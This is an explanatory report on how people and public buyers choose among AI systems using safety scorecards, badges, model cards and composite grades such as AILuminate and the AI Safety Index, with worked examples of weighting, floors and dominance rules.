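# How people choose among AI systems from safety scorecards, badges and model cards

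## What scorecards, badges and model cards tell a chooser

AI systems differ in how often they produce dangerous, illegal or private material, and in how well their makers guard against it. People choosing among them often work from a summary of safety tests rather than the test results. Common summaries are safety scorecards, badges and model cards, some written by developers and others by public institutes, contractors or campaign groups.

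Suppose a city housing office is choosing among three AI assistants, A, B and C, to answer tenants' questions. It has a safety grade, a certificate and a model card for each. The office is the chooser, meaning the person or body that selects an AI system or decides which evaluation report to rely on. The testing body is whoever ran a test or awarded a mark, which is sometimes the company selling the product.

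A safety scorecard is a table or single mark that summarises several safety results for each system or company. The office's grade is a one-word scorecard. It gives a rough level that lets the office compare candidates quickly, but leaves out the testing body's questions, the replies, and the separate result on each dimension (a distinct safety property, such as privacy or resistance to manipulated instructions). A badge is a pass mark, seal or certificate. It shows even less, only that somebody vouches that the holder meets a standard, and a narrow pass looks the same as an easy one. A model card is a short structured document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. It gives the most detail of the three, but its author picks the tests, so the cards for A, B and C may have no test in common.

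Any of these formats can also leave out a property that matters to the chooser, which is called a hidden dimension. For the housing office, it might be how the assistant behaves forty messages into an angry conversation.

### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a machine-learning model should attach a one- or two-page model card. The card begins with basic facts (developer, date, version and type of model), followed by the intended uses and users and the uses the developer considers out of scope. It then lists factors that could change performance, such as the age of the people in a photograph or the light in the room, and gives the metrics, test data, training data and results. It ends with ethical considerations and caveats.

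Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to give results for each group of people and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible, because an average can hide a failure. In their sample card for a smile detector, the false discovery rate, which is the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this to someone choosing the program for photographs of a mixed public. The card also rules out using the program to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the pictures judged only how the faces looked.

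"Model Cards for Model Reporting" acknowledges that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its writer's honesty. The paper doubts that cards can soon be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and it recommends outside audits as well.

Brooks, Huang and Mace argue in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* that the cards companies write suit engineers but may be close to unreadable for anyone else. Their example is Meta's card for Llama 3.1, which describes the model as an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". They propose a plain-language card for policymakers, but in one of their own cases the problem was missing information, which plainer words would not fix. A model with more than a million downloads was trained on a family of image datasets in which a 2023 study found child sexual abuse material. Its card warned generally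 about uncurated data but did not mention the study.

The system cards that AI companies issued in 2025 and 2026 differ from the model cards proposed in 2018, although companies use the two names loosely. A system card is a long report on the safety testing of a released AI system. It can run past a hundred pages, where Mitchell and colleagues allowed two for a model card, so outsiders have more to check but also more to read. The 2018 card helps a reader judge whether a model suits a task and works equally well for different groups. A system card mostly records what happened when testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, and which safeguards the developer added. The developer still usually writes the document, so readers still depend on its honesty.

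### Four things a mark can describe

A mark on a product page may be about the company, the model, the finished product or the test itself, and these are easy to confuse.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is awarded to a company for meeting the international standard for managing AI. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM holds one for the management system behind its Granite language models. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, points out that the standard sets requirements for procedure and governance but does not specify the measurements that would show that a given model's risk is acceptable. The IBM certificate is therefore evidence about how IBM organises its work, not a test result for Granite.

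A deployed product combines a model, which is the trained network alone, with the filters, instructions and other parts between the network and the user. These additions can change a grade. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, two Mistral models each earned Fair through the company's programming interface and Good when a filter checked their output.

No company grade could have helped anyone choose between those versions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades company practices, so its F for Mistral applies to both the filtered and the unfiltered version. The two models date from 2024, so their grades are no guide to what Mistral sells now. In February 2026, the international network of public AI testing institutes had agreed on several principles for evaluating models but was still discussing how to extend evaluation to whole systems, according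 to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

A product grade applies only to the system that was tested. Under the rules in MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, any change that affects the path from prompt to reply makes a different system, including a new setting or new standing instructions. If the housing office buys assistant A and connects it to its own tenancy documents, the grade no longer applies to the system the tenants are using.

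Marks that rate the quality of an evaluation are rarer. MLCommons' *Resources* describes one, the UL Research Institutes' "Benchmarks' Benchmark", which rates how reliable benchmarks are. Evaluation Cards, which document how someone tested a system, serve a related purpose. A high rating for a benchmark means that it is reliable, but a system may still have done badly on it.

### From test to score, grade and rank

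MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots, mostly as products, and its documents explain each step from test to grade. The official test gives a chatbot 12,000 unpublished prompts in each language, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. The hazards include violent crime, self-harm, privacy, defamation and unqualified medical or financial advice. The chatbot replies once to each prompt, with no further conversation.

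A panel of language models then labels each reply as violating or not violating MLCommons' written standard. The labels don't record severity, so a mildly bad reply and a catastrophic one each count as one violation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate* that the hazard category comes from the prompt, so if a question about defamation draws out help with a fraud, the violation counts under defamation. MLCommons designed the panel to let few harmful replies through, and as a result it wrongly labels a fair number of harmless ones as violations.

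Counting the labels gives the score, which is the percentage of replies that violate the standard. Say that assistant A produces 66 violations in 12,000 replies, B produces 174 and C produces 186. Their scores are 0.55%, 1.45% and 1.55%. (These counts are invented for the calculation.)

MLCommons grades a system by dividing its score by that of a reference system. The reference score is the worse of the two best scores among "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Only the top grade, Excellent, uses a fixed limit instead. If the reference system produces 120 violations, or 1%, the grade bands are as follows.

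| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 replies, if the reference has 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies violate | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | 13 to 60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more | 360 or more |

These bands remain in use: Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, apply the same five to the consortium's newest benchmark.

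Assistants A and B are both graded Good, although B broke the standard more than two and a half times as often as A. B and C get different grades, but their counts differ by only 12 replies in 12,000. If the replies behave like independent draws, a fresh set of prompts would typically shift B's count by about 13 in either direction, which is more than the gap between B and C. Ghosh and colleagues think that labelling errors matter more than the choice of prompts, and they warn that the error band around one result can span several grades.

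A system's grade can also change even if the system doesn't. Suppose that better small models appear and the reference score falls from 1% to 0.6%. B's ratio then rises from 1.45 to about 2.4, and its grade drops from Good to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and regard the rising standard as a merit of the scheme. But a chooser should not compare grades from different years as if they were on the same scale.

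The overall grade also pools different hazards. It is a composite score, one number made from several dimensions, here by counting every reply equally. If 60 of A's 66 violations concern privacy, while B has 14 privacy violations and the reference has 10, then on privacy alone A is Poor, at six times the reference, and B is Good. An office that handles tenants' files would probably do better with B, even though A has the better overall score. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, so the office can find this out by opening the detailed report.

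The live scoreboard in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives DeepSeek V4 Pro scores of 49, 93 and 68, which average 70, a B. The scheme rates scores below 50 as Poor, so the 49 is Poor. Gemini 3 Flash, the next system down the list, scores 51, 87 and 62, which average 67. A floor is the lowest acceptable score on one dimension, however high the other scores are. A chooser who set a floor of 50 would reject DeepSeek V4 Pro and keep Gemini 3 Flash, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks higher.

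Ranking is the last step, and it discards the distances between scores. A comes first, B second and C third, but that order does not show that 108 violations separate A from B and only 12 separate B from C. Given the noise, B and C could easily swap. A system's rank interval is the range of positions it could hold given the uncertainty of its scores, and for both B and C it is second to third. A rank also depends on which systems were included. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA whose providers forbade benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

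MLCommons' own documents differ on how much people should rely on the final grade. Ghosh and colleagues intend the single top-level grade for nontechnical people who ask questions such as "Should I buy this system?" In its FAQ, MLCommons advises the same people not to rely on the benchmark alone. It also defines Good there in two ways, as a "competitive" level of safety and as the "minimum acceptable" level. A buyer who wants a margin of safety would treat these two levels quite differently.

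The AILuminate benchmark does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything could in principle earn a top grade. A good grade for ordinary use also does not show that a model will be as safe under deliberate attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned Very Good or Good on AILuminate in standard use, but that safety fell in every model when testers used prompts written to get round the safeguards. In February 2026, MLCommons nevertheless announced plans for a "risk label" that would condense benchmark results further for decision-makers and non-specialists, including those in procurement.

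### Who is choosing

The same badge is more useful to some choosers than to others. The housing office, as a public buyer, generally has to write down its requirements before bids arrive and treat all bidders alike, so a badge that only some candidates hold is awkward for it to use. A private firm has more room to ask a vendor for unpublished results and to negotiate safeguards in the contract.

Developers who pick a model to build on will add their own filters and instructions, so the grade of the bare model is a better starting point for them than a grade for someone else's finished product. A consumer choosing a chatbot app has little time and nobody to ask, and may see only the badge. Hospitals often choose for their patients, who can at most accept or refuse.

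These people may also want different things from one system. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance software. Its operators may care most about missing nobody, while the people under surveillance may care most about false alarms. A card that lists both error rates serves both groups, but whoever designs a composite score has already chosen how to weigh those rates, usually without the chooser noticing. To measure how much each feature matters to a group, researchers can run a discrete choice experiment, in which people pick between described options whose features vary at random.

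## How people choose among AI systems today

Most evidence on how people choose AI systems comes from interviews with researchers, product teams and city officials about their own habits. The interviews cover ability scores, such as results on exam questions, more than safety grades, but they still show when people look at a summary and how much weight they give it.

### How a candidate gets onto the list

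For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers. Seven chose language models mainly on the advice of peers, and one said that recommendations accounted for 90% of what they used. Cost drove the choice for five. Five had little or no awareness of leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by test scores or users' votes. One picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab.

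These researchers did not place especially high trust in outside testers. One trusted peers most, third-party companies next, and the model's own developer least. Several waited for others to try a new model before using it themselves. Once the researchers had a model that was good enough, they tended to keep using it across projects, so they might never consult a safety summary published later.

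All eight interviewees distrusted leaderboard rankings. Seven pointed out that companies can tune models to do well on a fixed test, and one brought up Llama 4, which Meta had submitted to a public ranking in a different version from the one it released. Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight still used rankings as a rough way to narrow their options, but a chart in the same paper shows only three using leaderboards as a filter. Three seems the more likely figure for past behaviour, because five of the eight barely knew of leaderboards before the interview, when the researchers showed them examples.

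Eight interviews can show that a habit exists, but they are very weak evidence of how common it is. Sadeghi and colleagues did not recruit at random; they found participants through one Canadian university department and personal referrals. Even in a random sample, seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 47% to more than 99% (a 95% confidence interval), and five out of eight with anything from 24% to 91%. All eight participants were also choosing tools for their own research, which is very different from a city choosing a service for its tenants.

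### What a score settles

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who used benchmarks at work or had decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight in product jobs and three in policy.

All 19 used scores to compare one model with another, or a new version with the old one. Bad scores had more influence than good ones. When scores dropped, teams would look for a mistake, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A high score did not lead as directly to a model's release.

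This is some evidence, though not strong, that a summary works better for rejecting candidates than for picking a winner. Several examples concern models that the interviewee's own team was building, and a buyer, unlike the team, can't send a finished product back for debugging. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a model, or hold one back, because of a benchmark.

Academic researchers often needed only the score, because they could publish if it beat the previous best. Product and policy staff needed to know whether a model was good enough, but a comparison shows only which model is better. One engineer described a legal benchmark on which every model scored between 70% and 80%. Those scores might be excellent if human lawyers score 60%, or useless if the work demands 99%, and he could not tell which from the benchmark alone.

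The test tasks also differed from the work people wanted the models to do. A medical AI researcher found that multiple-choice questions were a poor guide to how a model would perform in a clinic. Another interviewee built safety tests for a company that defined "safe" by its own internal policy, so no public benchmark measured it. His team also avoided combining its results into one score, because one result often improved as another got worse. This annoyed developers who wanted a single target.

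Product and policy staff therefore did their own testing. Some built private benchmarks around the intended use, with help from specialists in the field. Others skipped benchmarks and examined the output by hand. People in all three lines of work thought human evaluation had to accompany the scores, but many found it expensive, and the model's developers did most of the hands-on testing. Hardy and colleagues warn that interviewees may have wanted to look competent, and that they recruited mostly men.

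For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the city of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Leaderboards confused even the technical staff, who did not recognise common benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They also said that seeing raw scores would tempt them to choose the top-scoring model over others that would do the job equally well and better suit the city's other values.

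The product staff in Hardy's study distrusted high scores, while Amsterdam's officials expected to follow them. The most likely reason is that the product staff could run further tests. An official who has only one score per model, and no practical way to get another, has less reason to reject it.

Amsterdam responded by building its own comparison table, with ratings from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy and honesty alongside cost, energy use, bias and openness. The experts and staff who shaped it had different priorities. Six of the seven experts who answered the city's questionnaire gave inclusion the top mark. The 429 staff who answered similar questions about the city's chatbot cared far more about quality and accuracy, and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower than the experts did. The experts also gave the handling of violent or harmful language a lower priority, and the first version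 of the table has no column for it.

In Amsterdam, the official who chooses may be an engineer, a product owner or a policymaker, depending on the project. Some teams wanted more guidance from politicians on sensitive projects.

### What public buyers do with vendors' documents

American cities mostly buy AI through the procedures they use for everything else. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven cities. For a large purchase, a city publishes a request for proposals, and vendors respond in writing. In one city, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They met to compare scores and invited the top three vendors to give a live demonstration.

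Cities then had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled system. Until then, they relied on the vendor's paperwork and demonstration. After harms appeared in use, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

IT staff often carried out the only review of an AI purchase. They looked at security, ease of use and whether the product would work with the city's existing systems. Ordinary software reviews rarely check whether the product works as claimed, because buyers assume the vendor programmed it correctly. Vendors tended not to volunteer basic information. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

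Several cities have begun to ask vendors for more information, using questions from the AI FactSheet, a form that the GovAI Coalition of state and local governments wrote for vendors. The form has 23 open-ended questions and resembles a model card, but it covers a product on sale to governments. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

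The forms scored best on explaining what a product was for, with 16 of the 39 earning the top mark. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that competitors could obtain their answers through public-records laws. Some vendors had built their products on another company's model and did not know the answers.

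Buyers can hardly reject a product over a bad result if the form doesn't include any results. Officials instead used the forms as a starting point for conversation and follow-up questions. A privacy specialist said that one vendor answered more openly because it knew the form was not a "gotcha". A finance specialist didn't want the technical detail and cared only about how a product would solve the problem. When the forms fell short, agencies often relied on certificates for company practices, such as those for ISO standards.

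Whether a vendor has completed the form can matter more than what the form says. Vendors must submit one to join the coalition or sell to its member agencies, but the coalition mostly checks that the answers are complete and leaves individual governments to check their accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to award a quality certificate based on the form alone.

Safety information sometimes rules out an AI system. Johnson and colleagues mention employees whose purchasing process let them walk away from "red flags". But cost is a better-documented reason for rejection, and four of their interviewees described AI systems that their cities turned down as too expensive.

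Hospitals have more reason than most buyers to check an AI system before relying on it, but many don't. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites one survey in which 71% of the hospitals that had adopted AI tested it for accuracy and 57% tested it for bias. In another, only 44% checked for bias locally. The surveys differ, so these figures don't show a trend. In Britain, participants in a workshop on buying AI for the National Health Service suggested that purchasing frameworks, through which health bodies buy from listed suppliers, should store model cards and clinical evidence for buyers to check. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* presents this as a future improvement, which suggests that buyers could not rely on the frameworks to provide those documents.

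### Whether a better card changes what people pick

Model cards can influence a choice only if they exist and contain something useful. Researchers have studied this mainly on Hugging Face, where developers publish models for others to download. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found cards for about 40% of the site's models in July 2022. By 2025 the share had risen to 67%, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), but half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words.

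Information on risks is much scarcer. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual check in which 96% of cards lacked details of bias, risks and limitations. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found some material on intended use, limits, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models, but it used a keyword search that a card could pass by describing intended use alone. Someone comparing two little-known models will probably find nothing about the limits of either. A full card is also a poor sign of a good model, because *Model Hubs and Beyond* found only a weak link between a card's completeness and the model's performance.

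*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 43% of the models on Hugging Face had a card in October 2022, and that those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. This does not show that cards bring in users, since developers may take more care documenting models that are already popular.

To test whether model cards affect downloads, Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 models. They chose these from the 5,000 most downloaded, and all were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. One of the team, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. It then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar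 models whose cards it hadn't changed.

The comparison models are there to remove changes that would have happened anyway:

*Effect of the card = change in downloads for models given a card − change for comparison models*

In the first batch, downloads rose 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch, downloads rose 29.0% for the models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. The average rise across all 42 models with new cards was about 12%, and roughly nine-tenths of it came from the 16 models in the second batch.

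Liang and colleagues claim only that detailed cards are "moderately correlated" with more downloads. They point to the small number of models and suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The holiday is a weak explanation, because it fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after the upload for both batches. The two batches gave different results, and settling which is closer to the truth would take a larger study that assigns models to new cards at random, which Liang and colleagues also call for.

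Even a firm result would not have shown that people choose on safety. The new cards added several kinds of information at once, and clear instructions for running a model could have raised downloads even if the section on its limits had no effect. Some visitors may have read about those limits and gone elsewhere, but new users could have offset that loss in the total. Downloading a model is also a small commitment, and many people do it only to try the model.

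### From shortlist to decision

Together, these accounts support a sequence of four steps. The sequence is reconstructed from what people remembered and from separate groups of choosers, and in practice people skip or repeat steps.

| Step | What choosers do | Where a safety summary can have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | Collect names from colleagues, familiar brands, leaderboards or vendors' bids | Little, unless the names come from a table that includes safety results |
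| Screen | Drop candidates over cost, security, poor scores or missing paperwork | The most, since one bad result can remove a candidate |
| Trial | Try the system on their own tasks, or watch a demonstration | Some, by showing which weaknesses to test |
| Decision | Weigh the trial against cost and contract terms | Some, as grounds for demanding safeguards or walking away |

Safety summaries are most promising at the screening stage, when people are already looking for reasons to shorten the list. But a summary can help them do that only if it has comparable results for every candidate. If the housing office has a privacy result for assistant A and only a statement of good intentions for B, it may penalise A for having published a result. Officials who ask the vendor about missing results avoid this, but they also keep that candidate on the list.

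Public buyers often sign a contract after seeing only a live demonstration, so they have to rely on a safety summary more than a software team does, since the team can test three models in an afternoon. The summary will still have little effect on their choice unless the request for proposals makes safety a scoring criterion.

Cheap and free tools can bypass the whole sequence. In some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, employees could buy anything below a set price without competitive bidding or contract negotiation, and IT staff might find out only afterwards. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover these purchases too. In a city without one, a housing officer could hear about a free chatbot from a colleague and use it on tenants' letters the same day, with no safety check beyond what the officer chose to look up.

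## Setting requirements and combining several safety scores

A city that makes safety a criterion in its request for proposals also needs a rule for turning several safety scores into one choice, because few candidates score best on every measure. One assistant may refuse nearly every harmful request but be easy to trick, while another resists tricks but leaks personal data.

### Why requirements come first

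Suppose the housing office now has four candidate systems and three test results for each. The imaginary scores below show the percentage of test prompts that each system handled properly. Manipulated instructions are messages or documents written to make an assistant break its own rules.

| System | Harmful requests refused | Resistance to manipulated instructions | Privacy | Average, equal weights | Average, half the weight on manipulated instructions |
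|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 | 94 | 84 | 78 |
| B | 85 | 82 | 82 | 83 | 82.75 |
| C | 90 | 89 | 64 | 81 | 83 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With equal weights, A comes first. With half the weight on manipulated instructions, C comes first, a quarter of a point ahead of B. If manipulated instructions get 40% and the other two get 30% each, B comes first with 82.9. All three weightings sound sensible, so an official who sets the weights after seeing the scores can choose any of the three systems and defend the choice. This can happen without bad faith. Amsterdam's staff expected raw scores to sway them, and scores can easily influence people as they choose weights.

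Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that weights and acceptance limits are decisions about risk, which people should fix before seeing any test results. The paper is theoretical and concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, but this argument applies to any purchase based on several scores. Lonkar also points out that how serious an error is depends on the use. A wrong date does little harm in a search index but a lot when it sets a legal filing deadline. Similarly, the housing office needs a stricter privacy requirement for an assistant that opens tenants' files than for one that only explains how to report a broken boiler.

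A usable requirement specifies the property, the test, the version of the product and the lowest acceptable result. It should also state how to treat a product with no result, because otherwise officials will have to decide after they know which vendor is affected. Such requirements cover only properties that somebody has measured, and some important properties may have no score.

A buyer that sets its limits without seeing any scores could choose one that no product meets, or one that every product meets. To avoid this, it could use published results for systems outside the competition to set the limits, and only then open the bids. If no candidate passes, the buyer should not relax the limits, since it would then be setting them after seeing the candidates' scores. A city that still needs a service could instead narrow the job, for example by denying the assistant access to tenants' files,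 and write new requirements for that smaller job.

### Four rules and what they pick

A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, with weights that sum to one:

*Average = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3)*

The weights work as exchange rates between scores. With equal weights, a point lost on privacy lowers the total as much as a point lost on refusals. If manipulated instructions get half the total weight and the other two scores split the rest equally, a point there is worth two points on either of the others. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) suggests finding such rates by asking people what they would pay for an improvement, such as a model that responds twice as fast. Officials could ask themselves how many points of refusal they would give up for one point of privacy. If no number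 of points would make up for a privacy score below 75, they want a minimum privacy score of 75.

A floor of 75 on every dimension removes A, because of its 60, and C, because of its 64. B beats the remaining system, D, in every column, so the office can pick B without setting any weights. Any floor from 65 to 82 leads to B, and a higher one rejects all four systems. The result of averaging depends much more on the exact numbers chosen. If the other two dimensions share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once manipulated instructions carry more than 36% of the weight, only three percentage points above an equal share, and C overtakes B above 48%.

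Choosing by worst dimension means ranking systems by their lowest score. B comes first with 82, followed by D with 80, C with 64 and A with 60. Compared with the equal-weight average, D moves from last to second and A drops from first to last.

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. In the table, B dominates D, and there are no other such pairs. A chooser who cares only about these three scores can therefore drop D, whatever the weights.

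Dominance rarely narrows the choice much further than that. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) applied it to the published results of two test suites for language models. It eliminated one of the eight models in DecodingTrust and at most ten of the 21 in TrustLLM.

| Rule | Result here | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | A with equal weights | Strength on one dimension really does make up for weakness on another | Can hide a serious weakness |
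| Floors | B and D pass, and B dominates D | Some failures are unacceptable whatever the other scores | Treats a near miss like a disaster |
| Worst dimension | B | Attackers are likely to find the weakest point | Ignores every score but the lowest |
| Dominance | Only D drops out | As a first step in any comparison | Seldom leaves one candidate |

Choosing by worst dimension also assumes that the scores are on comparable scales. A 60 on a very hard attack test may reflect better protection than a 94 on an easy privacy test, in which case the lowest score mostly shows which test is hardest. Scale also affects averages. If every candidate scores between 97 and 99 on refusals, that column can barely change the order, even with a large official weight. Setting a separate floor for each test avoids both problems, but the office then has to know what counts as a good result on each one.

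### Why an average can hide a critical weakness

When the dimensions are weighted equally, System A scores highest of the four systems overall, even though it is the least resistant to manipulated instructions. Lonkar calls this compensatory masking and proves that no set of weights can rule it out if at least two dimensions count toward the overall score.

1. Choose any weights. Let *w* be the weight of the critical dimension, so the others share 1 − *w*, which is more than zero.
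2. Imagine a lopsided system that scores 0 on the critical dimension and 100 on all the others. Its average is 100 × (1 − *w*).
3. Imagine an even system that scores the same number, *b*, on every dimension. Its average is *b*.
4. Choose a *b* that is above 0 and below 100 × (1 − *w*). The lopsided system now has the higher average, and the even system is better on the critical dimension.

If the critical dimension has half the weight, a system that scores 0 on it and 100 on everything else averages 50 and beats a system that scores 40 throughout. Raising the critical weight to 90% doesn't prevent this, because the lopsided system then averages 10 and still beats a system that scores 5 throughout.

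Nobody would buy either of those last two systems. The proof establishes that masking is possible under any weights, and says nothing about how often it happens. For that, a chooser needs to know how big a lead it takes to cover a weakness. Suppose one system trails another by *d* points on the critical dimension. It still wins if its average lead on the other dimensions is greater than

*d × w ÷ (1 − w)*

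A trails B by 22 points on manipulated instructions but leads by 13 and 12 points on the other two scores, an average of 12.5. If manipulated instructions have weight *w* and the other two scores share the rest equally, A wins when its average lead exceeds 22 × *w* ÷ (1 − *w*). With equal weights, that threshold is 11 points, so A wins. If *w* rises to 40%, the threshold is 14.7 points and A loses.

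Real results contain similar cases. Among the eight DecodingTrust models that Steinle compared, all from 2023, the small version of Llama 2 had the highest plain average. But it scored 40.6 on the machine ethics tests, while GPT-3.5, which had the second-highest average, scored 86.4. Someone choosing a model to advise on sensitive personal matters might well have preferred GPT-3.5.

Lonkar's acceptance rule still uses composite scores, but a system must first meet every critical floor. It must also reach a minimum average, and only systems that pass both tests are then compared by their averages. A system with uneven scores can still come out ahead, but not if any score is below its floor.

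### Floors when the test is small

A floor is less strict than it looks if the test had few prompts. B's privacy score of 82 clears the floor of 75. If B earned that score by handling 41 of 50 prompts properly, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 71% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). With the same score on 400 prompts, the limit is about 79%. Lonkar would compare the floor with this limit, so B would pass only on the larger test.

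Perfect scores need the same caution. If a system fails none of *n* independent tests, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 100 tests without a failure, this limit is about 3%. To show a failure rate below 1%, the office would need 299 tests without a failure, and to show a rate below 0.1%, 2,995. To have 95% confidence in three such limits together, rather than in each separately, it would need 408 tests per dimension instead of 299, using a simple correction that splits the permitted 5% error three ways.

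These figures assume that the tests are independent. Lonkar warns that documents from the same template tend to go wrong together, and the same is probably true of prompts that reword one another. A minimum score meant to rule out rare disasters can therefore require a lot of testing, and a buyer who sets one should find out how many prompts the score is based on.

### The AI Safety Index under each rule

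The best-known composite safety grade for AI companies is the overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains, and sent it to seven outside experts. Each expert gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the grades to numbers on the American university scale, with A at 4.0, B at 3.0 and F at 0, then averaged them within each domain and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

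| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
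| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, but the weights within a domain are unknown. The institute let each expert decide which indicators mattered most, and it keeps the individual grades confidential. User privacy, for example, is one of nine indicators under current harms, along with watermarking and military use. If the experts had weighted all nine equally, privacy would make up just under 2% of the overall grade. The housing office would learn almost nothing about privacy from that grade. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

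Anthropic's average score is 0.38 points higher than OpenAI's, which is 0.27 points higher than Google DeepMind's. If companies are ranked by their worst domain instead, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+ and Google DeepMind follows with a D. The other six companies all get an F, so Meta and Mistral rank equally, although their overall scores are a full point apart.

All nine companies got their lowest or joint-lowest grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic's overall C+ is an average that includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. A buyer who required at least a C in every domain would reject all nine companies. A buyer who required it only in the five domains other than existential safety would be left with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind would fail because of its C- for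 governance.

Dominance determines more of the ranking here than it did in Steinle's data. By letter grade, Anthropic is at least as good as OpenAI in every domain and better in four, and OpenAI is at least as good as Google DeepMind in every domain and better in three. Any weights would then put the top three in the same order, which supports that order better than the averages do. However, the institute names OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment, where all three companies have a C+, so the unrounded scores presumably differ. Even so, with the other domains weighted equally, OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if risk assessment took more than half of the total weight.

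The weight given to each domain matters more further down the table. Meta is fourth overall, but it has a D- for current harms, the domain that includes safety benchmark results, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both have a C-. Z.ai is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall, which is too small a gap to justify choosing one over the other. Converting their domain grades back into numbers and averaging them puts Alibaba Cloud ahead instead, by 0.68 to 0.57, because the letters don't show how close each score was to the next grade.

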